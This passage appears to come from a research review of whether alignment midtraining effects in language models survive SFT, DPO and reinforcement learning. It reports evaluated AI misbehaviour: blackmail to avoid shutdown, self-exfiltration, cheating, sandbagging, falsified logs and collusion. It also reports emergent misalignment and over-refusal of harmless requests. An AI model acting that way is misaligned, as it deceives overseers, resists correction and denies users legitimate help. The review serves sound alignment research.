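| Alignment, midtraining only | 6.0% | 20.2% | 54% | 40% |
| Alignment, after midtraining | 0.9% | 14.4% | 61% | 32% |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 26% | 25% |
| Misalignment, after midtraining | 73.5% | 47.5% | 23% | 21% |

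Documents added late in training changed the base models more, and post-training then undid more of the change. The model trained on alignment documents in the extra run lost a good part of its advantage, but that advantage had been so large that the model still ended at 14%, close to the 12% of the model trained on eleven times as many from the start. A developer who cares about the final assistant might reasonably choose the extra run, which uses far fewer documents, even though a smaller fraction of its effect survives post-training.

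These runs do not show whether timing or amount matters more, because the models with documents throughout both started earlier and received far more text. The two late versions received equal amounts, but invented documents made up 1% of the data in midtraining and half of it in the extra run.

Post-training removed about three quarters of the harm from late misalignment documents, and clearly less of the benefit from late alignment documents. This makes sense if post-training pushes models towards good conduct, since it would then oppose the effect of the misalignment documents and push in the same direction as the alignment documents. The difference is a further reason not to infer how much of the benefit of safety pretraining survives from experiments like those of Zhang and colleagues, who planted bad behaviour and measured how much of it remained.

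Filtering gave little benefit beyond that of the alignment documents. A base model trained on filtered data and the documents had a rate of 4.2%, 5 points better than one trained with the documents alone. After post-training, the difference was under 2 points, within the margin of error.

### Training the assistants further

If post-training only covers up what a model learned in pretraining, further training on harmless data should bring it back. In December 2025, Tice and colleagues posted a draft that reported this effect. After they trained their assistants on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions, the models appeared to drift back towards their rates before post-training. The unfiltered and misalignment models got worse, and the other two got better.

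The researchers later repeated the experiment with more data and a slightly different mixture, and the drift disappeared. They now say in a footnote to the draft that they were "mostly reading tea leaves". In the January 2026 paper, which used 728 million tokens, the models generally did not drift after post-training.

For most of the models, this is a weak test of reversion. Post-training had moved the unfiltered model by less than 4 points and the alignment model by about 3, so even a complete return to the base rates would have widened the gap only from 29 points to 36. The misalignment model had much further to go. Full reversion would have raised its rate by 24 points, and Tice and colleagues saw no such return in any pretraining condition. That counts against elasticity as Ji and colleagues describe it, at least for this behaviour and this kind of further training. It also differs from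 the reversion that Maini and colleagues saw after school mathematics. (The multiple-choice questions had already appeared in midtraining, so this further training was partly revision.)

No pretraining condition made the models consistently more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned all four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports recommendations. Training on such narrow material can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment, and this happened in every model. For example, after fine-tuning on the financial advice, the alignment model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

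### What a single size can say about scale

The result shows that post-training doesn't always erase differences from pretraining in models with 6.9 billion parameters, but it can't show whether post-training erases them more completely as models get larger.

The test may also overstate how much the alignment documents help. They helped even on the textbook questions, which no documents had been written to cover, but the same model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dilemmas. Tice and colleagues tried two less closely matched mixtures in midtraining. One was public-domain fiction, including *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion. The other told stories about a virtuous character with a made-up name, and the researchers then told the model that it was that character. Both did far worse than the matched documents. The researchers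 concede that the similarity between documents and test may be the main reason, though they also note that much of the text in novels is plot and scenery.

Tice and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues as evidence that the effects of pretraining grow with model size and data quantity, though they say the exact scaling behaviour is unknown. Ji and colleagues found that larger models returned faster towards their earlier behaviour when further training opposed their post-training. This supports the claim less than it seems to, because it doesn't show that larger models keep more of a gap straight after post-training. Tice and colleagues also tested for reversion themselves and found none.

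Running the same test on much larger models would bring back the floor effect. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2 chose the bad action on fewer than 1% of the questions when asked to be helpful, harmless and honest. It could recognise the bad action, since it chose it 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A safety-pretrained model could beat a standard model with such a low score by at most 1 percentage point.

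### Is pretraining a minority influence?

The AI Futures Project expects the opposite. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the development of dangerous AI that Tice and colleagues used as a source for their questions. Some readers had worried that publishing such scenarios would teach future models to act them out. In reply, the group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's final alignment and that post-training matters much more.

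The essay bases its case partly on the behavior of Claude 4, the current model when it was published. Claude 4 behaved like the helpful assistant it had been trained to be, not like the Terminator, despite all the films and novels in its pretraining data. It showed an interest in animal welfare, which its developer shares but most internet text lacks. Even its faults, such as flattering users, seemed to come more from what post-training had rewarded than from pretraining.

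The essay also cites an estimate that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks would grow from 1–10% of training compute to about 50% by 2026. AI Futures Project admits that nobody has shown that a training stage's share of compute determines its share of influence on a model's values, but expects the two to be related.

The third part is a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a version of Claude became more likely to cheat on its tasks after training on documents about Claude cheating. Later training that taught only the answer format left some of this tendency in place. Every kind of post-training that addressed behaviour reduced it steeply, though a slight increase remained in one condition.

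Tice and colleagues' results seem at first to contradict this. Post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate by less than 4 points, while the alignment documents, about 1% of the pretraining data, still made a 29-point difference after post-training. On this test, pretraining had a much larger effect than post-training.

But the two conflict less than they seem to. SFT used about 4 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the models had been trained on before it, so an argument based on the quantity of training would also lead us to expect pretraining to dominate here. Post-training also barely addressed the tested behaviour, so it resembles the format-only training in the Anthropic experiment more than the kinds that worked. Most personality differences disappeared, as AI Futures Project would expect when post-training does address a behaviour.

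Other models in Tice and colleagues' results also favour the AI Futures view. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are open models with about 7 billion parameters, and neither was trained on the alignment documents. With the "AI assistant" prompt, their post-trained versions chose the bad action on 13% and 14% of the article questions, about as often as the alignment model at 12%, so a model can reach this score without the documents. Tice and colleagues copied most of their post-training from OLMo 3 but left out the reinforcement learning. That stage may explain why the OLMo models did about as well without the documents, but so may their different pretraining data or greater ability. OLMo 3 scored 86% on the school mathematics test, against 35% for the unfiltered model.

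The filtering result fits the AI Futures argument least well. According to the essay, stories about bad AI shape a model only when they are very prominent in its training, and those in ordinary web text are not. Yet filtering them out lowered the base model's rate by 14 points, and 10 of those points survived post-training. Other explanations are possible, because the filter was broad and there was only one run for each model. Another result supports the essay. Adding 5.5 billion tokens of misalignment documents raised the base model's rate by only 6 points on the article questions and by almost nothing on the textbook ones.

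AI Futures Project's argument is about how much post-training a model receives and what that training covers, and it makes no claim about parameter counts. It therefore predicts more complete erasure in larger models only if developers give those models proportionally more post-training. If they do, erasure could be more complete in larger commercial models even if size itself had no effect.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* applied heavier post-training, with reinforcement learning, to models trained on the same documents. Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the Tice study, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" once models go through commercial-scale post-training. It has largely given up full pretraining runs and now tests whether good midtraining can protect an open 120-billion-parameter model from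 bad habits learned in reinforcement learning.

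## 2026: midtraining followed by reinforcement learning in larger models

The 6.9-billion-parameter models of Tice and colleagues kept most of their safety gap after post-training, but that post-training did not include reinforcement learning. In March 2026 OpenAI trained a model built like a commercial one on some of the same documents, then applied reinforcement learning. The difference between training on good and bad documents persisted on questions that closely resembled the documents and mostly vanished on others. Two months later, researchers at Anthropic reported that the effect of a different set of documents had lasted through reinforcement learning. These results don't isolate the effect of model size, because the documents, the post-training and the tests also changed.

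### The same documents in a model the size of o4-mini

OpenAI started with a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that it had released in 2025. The company does not publish parameter counts, so the model is presumably larger than 6.9 billion parameters, but nobody outside can say by how much. After standard pretraining, the researchers made three versions:

- one trained on 230,000 invented documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI chooses the good action
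- one trained on the same number of documents in which an AI chooses the bad action
- one that skipped this step

The documents came from the midtraining part of the collection that Tice and colleagues had released. In one, an AI monitoring a data centre has to choose between honesty and deception while reviewing another AI's code.

All three versions then went through the same post-training, SFT followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have strengthened or interfered with the effect of the documents. The finished models scored about the same on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain the results. In every safety test, the models reasoned in writing before they answered or acted.

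### Results by distance from the documents

The closest tests were the two-choice questions from Tice and colleagues. The three models ranked as expected on these, with the alignment model best and the misalignment model worst. The gaps between the models were smaller than at 6.9 billion parameters, and smaller still on the textbook questions, which have no matching documents.

All three models also chose the good action far more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had, which may partly explain the smaller gaps. In the earlier study, models that saw the documents only in midtraining chose the bad action on 20% of the article questions if the documents were alignment documents and 47% if they were misalignment documents, a gap of 27 points, or 1.25 in log-odds. If the worse of two models chose the bad action only 5% of the time, the same gap in log-odds would put the better one at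 1.5%, just 3.5 points lower. A much smaller gap in points between models that rarely choose the bad action is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning removed any of the difference.

OpenAI says the harm from the misalignment documents tends to disappear during reasoning training. On the two-choice questions, however, it reports that the misalignment model's score rose during reinforcement learning and then fell again, while the other two models' scores stayed level or fell slightly.

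Seven chat tests were less closely related to the documents. They covered, among other things, compliance with the company's published rules for its models, deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT use, and willingness to remove safety checks. The alignment and misalignment models did about equally well on five of the seven. The alignment model did better in a scenario where a model facing replacement can blackmail someone, and the misalignment model did better on a set of difficult trade-offs in fields such as health and law.

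The alignment model and the model trained on stories of AIs behaving badly both matched or beat the model without documents on every chat test, and beat it substantially on those last two. Because the two had much the same advantage, it is hard to credit the good behaviour in the alignment documents.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which may have helped it learn good behavior during reinforcement learning. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved as that training went on. But the third model received no extra text, and there was no fourth model trained on 340 million tokens about something else, so the benefit could come from the subject or from the additional training. The researchers also raise the possibility that such documents make a model better at noticing when someone is testing it, which is a real concern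 for documents that consist largely of AI safety scenarios.

The furthest tests had the models act as agents, using tools over several steps. Some checked for covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose. Others were coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The alignment model did best at not colluding with another AI agent and not falsifying logs, and worst on a task about checking long documents. The three models' average scores across all the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

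### Why this is not a clean test of size

At 6.9 billion parameters, 81% of the alignment model's advantage survived post-training, but that model had read alignment documents throughout pretraining. When the documents were added only in midtraining, Tice and colleagues found that 54% of the benefit and 26% of the harm survived. OpenAI also added its documents late, so timing alone could explain a good part of the apparent drop from 81%.

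The documents probably also made up a much smaller share of the training data. In the earlier midtraining runs, about 500 million tokens of documents were roughly 0.09% of everything the model had been trained on. If the o4-mini-sized model had been trained on 10 trillion tokens, its 340 million would be 0.0034%, about 27 times less. However, OpenAI's extra stage contained no other text, so the documents were very concentrated during that stage. The researchers acknowledge that 340 million tokens may not have been enough.

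The models also differed in post-training. The earlier ones had SFT and DPO with a small share of safety examples, while the larger ones had SFT and reinforcement learning with none. The usual argument for erasure is that safety training teaches a standard model what a safety-pretrained model has already learned. That cannot have happened here without safety examples. If the gap closed, it closed during training on mathematics and code, which is a different mechanism from the one in the hypothesis.

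Most of the tests on which the gap vanished also had no counterpart in the earlier study, and models that reason before answering may behave differently from models that choose an option directly. OpenAI tracked scores during reinforcement learning instead of reporting a gap between base models, so the fraction of that gap that survived can't be calculated. The same pipeline might have produced the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model.

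### A lead that lasted through reinforcement learning

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes did drastic things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried several remedies, including training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and character Anthropic wants the model to have, and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was aimed at blackmail or the other test scenarios, and many described ordinary difficult conversations.

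A short round of ordinary SFT followed training on the documents. After SFT, the blackmail rate was 19% with a large collection of documents and stories, compared with 65% without them. This gap is large in both percentage points (46) and log-odds (about 2.1).

To see whether such a gap would last, Kutasov and colleagues took a model of the Haiku class, Anthropic's smallest, and prepared four versions:

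| Version | Constitutional documents | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chat and agentic data |
| 2 | Yes | The same general data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality examples of harmless behaviour |
| 4 | Yes | Answers about the model's own values and beliefs |

All four versions then had reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmlessness. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter account, reports that the versions that started out better aligned kept their lead throughout the run, both in admirable conduct and in the absence of bad conduct. Kutasov and colleagues also describe a positive interaction, in which documents and reinforcement learning together produce a better model than either would alone.

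Only versions 1 and 2 isolate the effect of the documents, because the other two also had better SFT data. A lead can shrink and still persist, so "maintained" does not mean that the surviving fraction was 100%.

Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a Haiku-class model. It barely lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the dilemmas, and progress stopped early. This is probably because the safety training of the time consisted almost entirely of chat, while the dilemmas have the model act on its own with tools. As at 6.9 billion parameters, a training stage that hardly changes a behaviour is unlikely to close a gap in it. So this may not be a harder test than OpenAI's, even though reinforcement learning for harmlessness should push every version towards the same good behaviour and the weakest version has the most room to improve.

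Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI when its safety training doesn't cover a situation. To support this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under other names than as Claude, apparently because its safety training was tied to the character called Claude. If this is right, how much of a pretraining difference survives depends on how well post-training covers the situation, and a large model with gaps in its post-training would keep as much of the difference as a small one.

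The two companies' results differ less than their headlines suggest. Blackmail was the only chat test on which OpenAI's alignment documents clearly beat its misalignment documents, and Kutasov and colleagues also report their largest gap on blackmail. Anthropic's documents described the values of the model being trained, while OpenAI's described fictional AIs. One company used reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and the other used it for mathematics and code. Any of these differences could matter more than model size, which neither company discloses.

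Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with Haiku-class and Sonnet-class models and say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale with model size. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but those models also had many other changes.

### Documents before fine-tuning at 32 billion parameters

Chloe Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) proposed a related method in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A developer first trains the model on documents that explain a specification (a written account of how the model should think and behave), then fine-tunes it on example answers that follow the specification. de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, re-examined two models from this work. Both began as Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and learned a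 philosophy centred on impermanence, which should make an AI less inclined to act in its own interest. One was trained on the documents and then fine-tuned on answers written by Claude Opus, while the other received only the fine-tuning.

The comparison therefore measures what the documents still contribute after both models have been trained on the same examples. The test uses fictional scenarios in which the model can commit murder or exfiltrate (smuggle out) data or a copy of itself.

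| Harmful actions | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Murder scenarios | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| Exfiltration scenarios | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.3% | 4.3% |

Qwen3-32B without any of this training misbehaves in roughly 40 to 46% of cases. Fine-tuning alone produced most of the reduction, and adding the documents lowered the rate by another 8 percentage points. That further drop came entirely from less exfiltration. On murder, the model with documents did slightly worse, a difference that is borderline significant with 300 trials each.

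These measurements can change with the judge used and with whether the models are run in the same session. De la Fuente and Conmy found that an earlier automatic judge had counted about twice as many murders as there were, and that the size of the error differed between models. In another comparison, a gap of 8 points shrank to 0.2 when they ran the models in the same session. They measured the two models in the table together, so this second problem does not affect that comparison.

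They then trained both models further on harmless general questions, with answers that Qwen3-32B had written itself. Both drifted back towards the original model's behaviour. At their worst points, the model with fine-tuning alone had lost 88% of its improvement and the model with documents had lost 39%. If, for example, both had started at 10% and the original model at 40%, they would have reached about 36% and 22%, a gap of roughly 15 points.

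Maini and colleagues had seen a hidden gap reopen in the same way at 1.7 billion parameters. A similar result in a model 19 times larger counts against the idea that the hidden difference disappears with size. The evidence is modest, partly because de la Fuente and Conmy ran each model once and used no reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning alone had also damaged the model more, cutting its score on graduate-level science questions from about 70% to 46%, compared with 57% for the model also trained on the documents. Further training on Qwen's own answers repaired that damage, and may have had more to undo in the more damaged model. Qwen3-32B is already a finished assistant, so the documents seem to have come after its maker's post-training, whereas ordinary midtraining comes before it.

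The order of training made a large difference. De la Fuente and Conmy found that mixing harmless answers written by Qwen into the fine-tuning data from the start did not worsen the model's behavior, and it misbehaved in only 4% of cases. In a separate run that added such answers after fine-tuning, the rate was 41%, about the same as with no alignment training.

*Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) tested midtraining on documents about a constitution. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the documents helped in several settings, but after SFT they helped less when the model had to resist active pressure or deal with a conflict. Safety verdicts in pretraining had a similar weakness at 1.7 billion parameters.

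### One size, different post-training

In one experiment, Baines and colleagues kept the model size fixed and changed the training method, which separates the effect of post-training from the effect of size.

The experiment used an invented job in which the model assigns crews to trading voyages. The model can follow a charter, which is a set of fairness rules that never mention money, or it can pick the cheapest crew. Midtraining documents described dispatchers who follow the charter. In all the later training examples, the crew chosen under the charter was also the cheapest, so the examples taught the job without showing whether to choose by charter or by price. The test used cases where the charter and price lead to different choices. If a model trained on the documents follows the charter more often than a control model, the documents must be the reason.

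The model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, has 26 billion parameters. After SFT on the ambiguous examples, the documents raised charter-following by 34%. After reinforcement learning on the same job, with no written reasoning, they raised it by only 8%, and both the model and its control preferred the cheap crew. When the models could reason first, the documents helped moderately before reinforcement learning and slightly less after it.

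The model's reasoning shows that it still remembered the charter after reinforcement learning but was less likely to act on it. It often used charter concepts to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting phrases it could only have seen in midtraining, and then chose the cheap crew anyway.

A group that tested a small model with SFT and a large one with reinforcement learning would see the benefit of the documents fall to a quarter. It might well attribute the drop to size, although the same drop occurs when model size is held constant. The experiment does have weaknesses. The control model had 50 million tokens of midtraining against 190 million, and most conditions had a single run. To get a model that could reason, the researchers also had to train the base model on the documents and then add the resulting change in its parameters to the public assistant. Still, the experiment is the most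 direct evidence that the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning can produce a difference as large as those people attribute to scale.

Reinforcement learning can erase less than instruction tuning does. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on documents that connect AI assistants with compassion for animals. Ordinary instruction tuning then greatly reduced the model's score on a test of compassionate reasoning, while reinforcement learning from a reward model for general helpfulness did not.

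The difference probably comes from what each training stage rewarded. Baines and colleagues' SFT had the model practise the job that the documents described, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh's instruction tuning had nothing to do with animals. Their reinforcement learning may also have changed the model less.

In another experiment, they compared two copies of the 8-billion-parameter model, one trained on documents and the other on questions and answers with a similar message. The documents copy scored 76.8% on the compassion test and the other scored 40.4%. After 2,500 examples of unrelated instruction tuning, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, which left 17% of the original gap. After 5,000 examples, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which left about 1%. Instruction tuning therefore erased nearly all of the difference in a fairly small model.

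Both copies had received compassion training, so the comparison does not measure a safety gap against a standard model. The documents also contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the answers did. About a third of the convergence came from the question-and-answer copy improving. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that their effect was more fragile than Tice and colleagues' because they trained an existing assistant on the documents instead of a base model. That explanation fits this experiment, but they describe their reinforcement learning experiment as starting from the base version, and instruction tuning erased much of the effect there too.

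### Three sizes with settings tuned for one

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) held their method constant while changing model size. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, they used midtraining to protect models from bad post-training data. The midtraining documents describe AIs that behave badly only in a special mode, marked by an invented word. The researchers then trained the models to give dangerous financial, medical and sports advice while the prompt said the mode was on, and tested them with it off.

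In an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, this worked fairly well. After SFT on the dangerous advice, the protected model gave such advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model that had the same prompts but no special midtraining. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward dangerous advice directly, a model with no protection gave it nearly every time. The model with the broadest set of documents stayed close to zero in every run. Midtraining can therefore have a strong effect after reinforcement learning in a large model, at least when the documents tell the model how to interpret that training. (A much simpler method, a prompt that openly asks for harmful advice during training, did better after SFT.)

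The same procedure did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model of the same family. At 550 billion parameters, it reduced misbehaviour on unrelated questions but hardly reduced the dangerous advice itself. O'Brien and colleagues had chosen the amount and type of documents by testing them at 120 billion parameters, then used the same choices at the other two sizes. This tuning, rather than size itself, may explain why the procedure worked best at 120 billion.

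The amount of training on these documents can greatly affect the result by itself. In the 120-billion-parameter model, 10 million tokens did little and 300 million worked best, with dangerous advice in 26% of answers. With 1.8 billion tokens, the rate rose to 38%. If the best amount differs between model sizes, a study that gives every model the same amount will suit some sizes better than others, and the differences it finds will reflect that choice as much as model size.

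### Why the studies do not line up by size

The table orders the studies by parameter count where that is public. For Tice and colleagues, it lists the model that was given alignment documents only in midtraining, which is the closest match to the other studies.

| Study | Parameters | Post-training | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | SFT and DPO, few safety examples | 39 points | 21 points (54%) |
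| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 8 billion | 5,000 unrelated instruction examples | 36 points | 0.5 points (1%) |
| Baines and colleagues | 26 billion | SFT on ambiguous examples | – | 34% |
| Baines and colleagues | 26 billion | Reinforcement learning on the same job, no reasoning | – | 8% |
| de la Fuente and Conmy | 32 billion | Alignment SFT, then benign SFT | 8 points, after alignment SFT | Wider, judging by losses of 39% and 88% |
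| O'Brien and colleagues | 120 billion | SFT on dangerous advice | – | 28 points |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Undisclosed (Haiku class) | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | 46 points in a related experiment | Lead persisted |
| OpenAI | Undisclosed (o4-mini size) | SFT and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, no safety training | – | Small on two-choice questions, none on average in agentic tests |

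The two smallest models are the closest in size but have nearly opposite results, which is a reason for caution about attributing differences to size. One was trained on documents about the behaviour of AI systems and given a test closely matched to them, while the other was trained on documents about animals and given a test of moral reasoning. The lower rows of the table also use "gap" in different senses. Baines and colleagues measure which of two acceptable motives a model follows, and O'Brien and colleagues measure how well a model withstands training meant to corrupt it. Four of the eight rows have no gap before post-training, so they have no surviving fraction to calculate.

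Even the parameter counts are not strictly comparable. The 26-billion-parameter Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion parameters for any one token, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model uses all of its parameters every time. Gemma belongs next to Qwen if the total count determines how strongly post-training affects a model, and above the top row if the count used per token does.

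The last two rows describe commercial models from the small end of their makers' ranges. Both models had reinforcement learning, but the benefit of the documents lasted in one, while in the other it mostly could not be distinguished from the effect of bad documents. Size is unlikely to explain this difference. More likely explanations are what the documents described and what the reinforcement learning rewarded.

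## 2026: models that match after instruction tuning and then diverge

In Maini and colleagues' models, a safety gap that instruction tuning had hidden reopened when the models were trained on school mathematics. Lu and colleagues found that models that match after instruction tuning can also diverge in the next normal stage of post-training, so a hidden difference can appear before an assistant is finished.

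### Six endings to one pretraining run

Lu and colleagues took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, from an early point in its pretraining, after about 49 billion tokens. They made six copies, which they call branches, and trained each on 500 million more tokens from a single source:

- educational web pages (the web branch)
- web text chosen with a different quality filter
- normative text about how AI should behave, including OpenAI's published rules for its models and surveys of people's values
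- safety text, made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts (the safety branch)
- mathematical web pages
- synthetic educational text

All six branches then had the same SFT on 100,000 examples and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs. Some of the SFT examples taught the models to refuse. The preference pairs rewarded helpfulness and did not target safety, and DPO made the models refuse less as a side effect.

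For a set of harmful requests b and a branch c, the researchers define

R_b = share of the requests in b that a model refuses

E_b(c) = R_b(c after SFT) − R_b(c after DPO)

P_b(c) = E_b(web) − E_b(c)

E is refusal erosion and P is protection. P is the change in a branch's refusal lead over the web branch during DPO, so it is positive if the branch loses less refusal than the web branch.

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch, to about 57% and 64%. The safety branch went from 1.3 points behind to 6.9 ahead, a swing of 8.2 points. The difference in log-odds between the safety and web branches also rose, from −0.13 to 0.29, so the divergence does not depend on measuring refusals in percentage points.

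The branches matched only approximately after SFT. No other branch differed significantly from the safety branch, but a test across all six gives F = 3.3, which is just significant at the 5% level with three runs per branch. Each run repeated SFT, DPO and the evaluation, but the researchers appear to have trained each 500-million-token ending only once. If so, the error bars leave out variation between pretraining runs.

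The average also depends heavily on one benchmark. Protection was 3.3 points on AdvBench, 5.2 on BeaverTails and 16.2 on XSTest-unsafe, which has only 200 prompts and accounts for about two thirds of the total.

### The same divergence under other training

Lu and colleagues then changed the later training. They replaced the preference data with user votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. They also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on two arithmetic tasks, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers and combining given numbers to reach a target. Finally, they repeated the original DPO experiment on Pythia-1B, a model from another family.

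| Model and later training | Refusal lost, web branch | Refusal lost, safety branch | Protection | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, DPO for helpfulness | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 25% |
| OLMo, DPO on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 25% |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 | 64% |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on number targets | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 42% |
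| Pythia, DPO for helpfulness | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 58% |

Both branches ended at about 59% accuracy on divisors and 40% on number targets, so the safety branch did not keep its refusals by learning less. In a single-run check, DPO also changed the parameters of both branches by almost exactly the same amount. Lu and colleagues searched the models' internals for a mechanism and did not find one.

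In both DPO experiments on OLMo, the safety text prevented about a quarter of the loss of refusal, even though the loss was more than three times as large in one as in the other. The number of points of refusal that the safety text preserves may therefore depend a good deal on how much the later training removes. None of this training taught safety. If a developer included refusals in the preference data, as Tice and colleagues did, the models in both branches would presumably lose less refusal and differ less from each other.

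The Pythia result is only supporting evidence, because the two branches had different refusal rates after SFT. The safety branch refused 79.6% of requests and the web branch refused 84.3%, but the safety branch still ended 10 points ahead.

Among the other kinds of text, filtered web text and mathematics did not help, and normative text had no consistent effect. The normative text contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety branch probably did not benefit just from seeing such phrases. Synthetic educational text, however, protected strongly on XSTest-unsafe, and after DPO its branch's overall refusal rate did not differ significantly from the safety branch's (p = 0.59). Text that is not about safety can apparently provide much of the same protection, but nobody has explained why.

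### More refusals, but not clearly less harm

The safety branch also refused more requests that it should have answered. When Lu and colleagues generated fresh answers to five sets of prompts, they measured the largest protection, 13.5 points, on OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of safe or borderline requests. On AdvBench, where every request is harmful, it was 3.1. The safety branch seems to have kept a general habit of refusing. It also scored 0.9 points lower on average across four multiple-choice tests. (The two Pythia branches refused OR-Bench-Hard prompts equally often, so the first cost may be avoidable.)

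In the main results, an answer counts as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appears near its beginning. WildGuard, a classifier that labels answers by their meaning, gave the same result 97 to 99% of the time. But its ratings of how harmful the answers were differed at most weakly between the branches, so the safety gap after DPO might be close to zero when measured by attack success rate.

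A likely reason is that these models are too weak to do much harm. Both branches scored about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would give. Such a model can stop refusing and still produce nothing useful to an attacker. A more capable model that stopped refusing would give harmful answers more often, so the same protection could prevent more harm. That is speculation, since Lu and colleagues tested no larger models.

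### Whether safety text has to come last

To test the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web text, but in opposite orders.

| Refusal lost during DPO, in points | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest-unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

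When the safety text came first, the model's refusals fell about as much as the original web branch's on AdvBench and XSTest-unsafe, and more on BeaverTails. Training on a further 500 million tokens of ordinary text had cancelled the safety text's benefit.

Other studies seem to disagree about timing. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* recommends starting early, although with ordinary decoding its safest assistants came from models whose interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that inserting data late worked nearly as well as inserting it throughout, and the finished models scored about 2 points apart.

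Much of the conflict goes away once we account for when the safety text stopped. In the timing study, every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, as did the model that Tice and colleagues trained on alignment documents throughout. Those studies compared early and late starts, while Lu and colleagues also tested an early stop. All three sets of results are compatible with models needing safety text near the end of pretraining, whether or not an early start adds anything. None of the three studies tested a large amount of early safety text followed by a long stretch of ordinary text.

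The amount of text might also matter. A model trained on safety data mixed into hundreds of billions of tokens, as in the timing study, might retain its effects through ordinary text that would erase the effects of 500 million tokens. The tests also differ in how strongly later training worked against the behaviour. DPO removed a third of the web branch's refusals, while the post-training used by Tice and colleagues barely affected the choices they measured, so even a weak effect could have lasted.

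The effect on over-refusal also differs. In the timing study, starting early made models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests under ordinary decoding, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues saw in OLMo. The timing study took its requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions that are much less likely to look harmful than the borderline prompts in OR-Bench-Hard.

For programming skill, *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that code works well at a high share of the training data if introduced early but needs a lower share if introduced late, and that a higher share cannot make up for a late start. Lu and colleagues, however, used only safety text for the final 500 million tokens, and it still worked, perhaps because a disposition to refuse takes less time to learn than programming does.

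What survives can also depend on how a developer runs the last phase, as well as on the text used in it. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that a short late phase of sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours parameter settings where small changes do little damage, reduced forgetting in OLMo-2-1B by 31% after post-training on mathematics. Lu and colleagues also tested a model that skipped the extra 500 million tokens. It lost 37.8 points of refusal during DPO, 5.6 more than the web branch, so even ordinary text at the end gave a little protection. Their comparison with the web branch controls for this protection.

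### Early exposure and later forgetting

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied a similar hidden difference outside safety. They pretrained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on either text about music or general instructions, and then fine-tuned them on something else, such as chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included up to one full pass of the post-training data.

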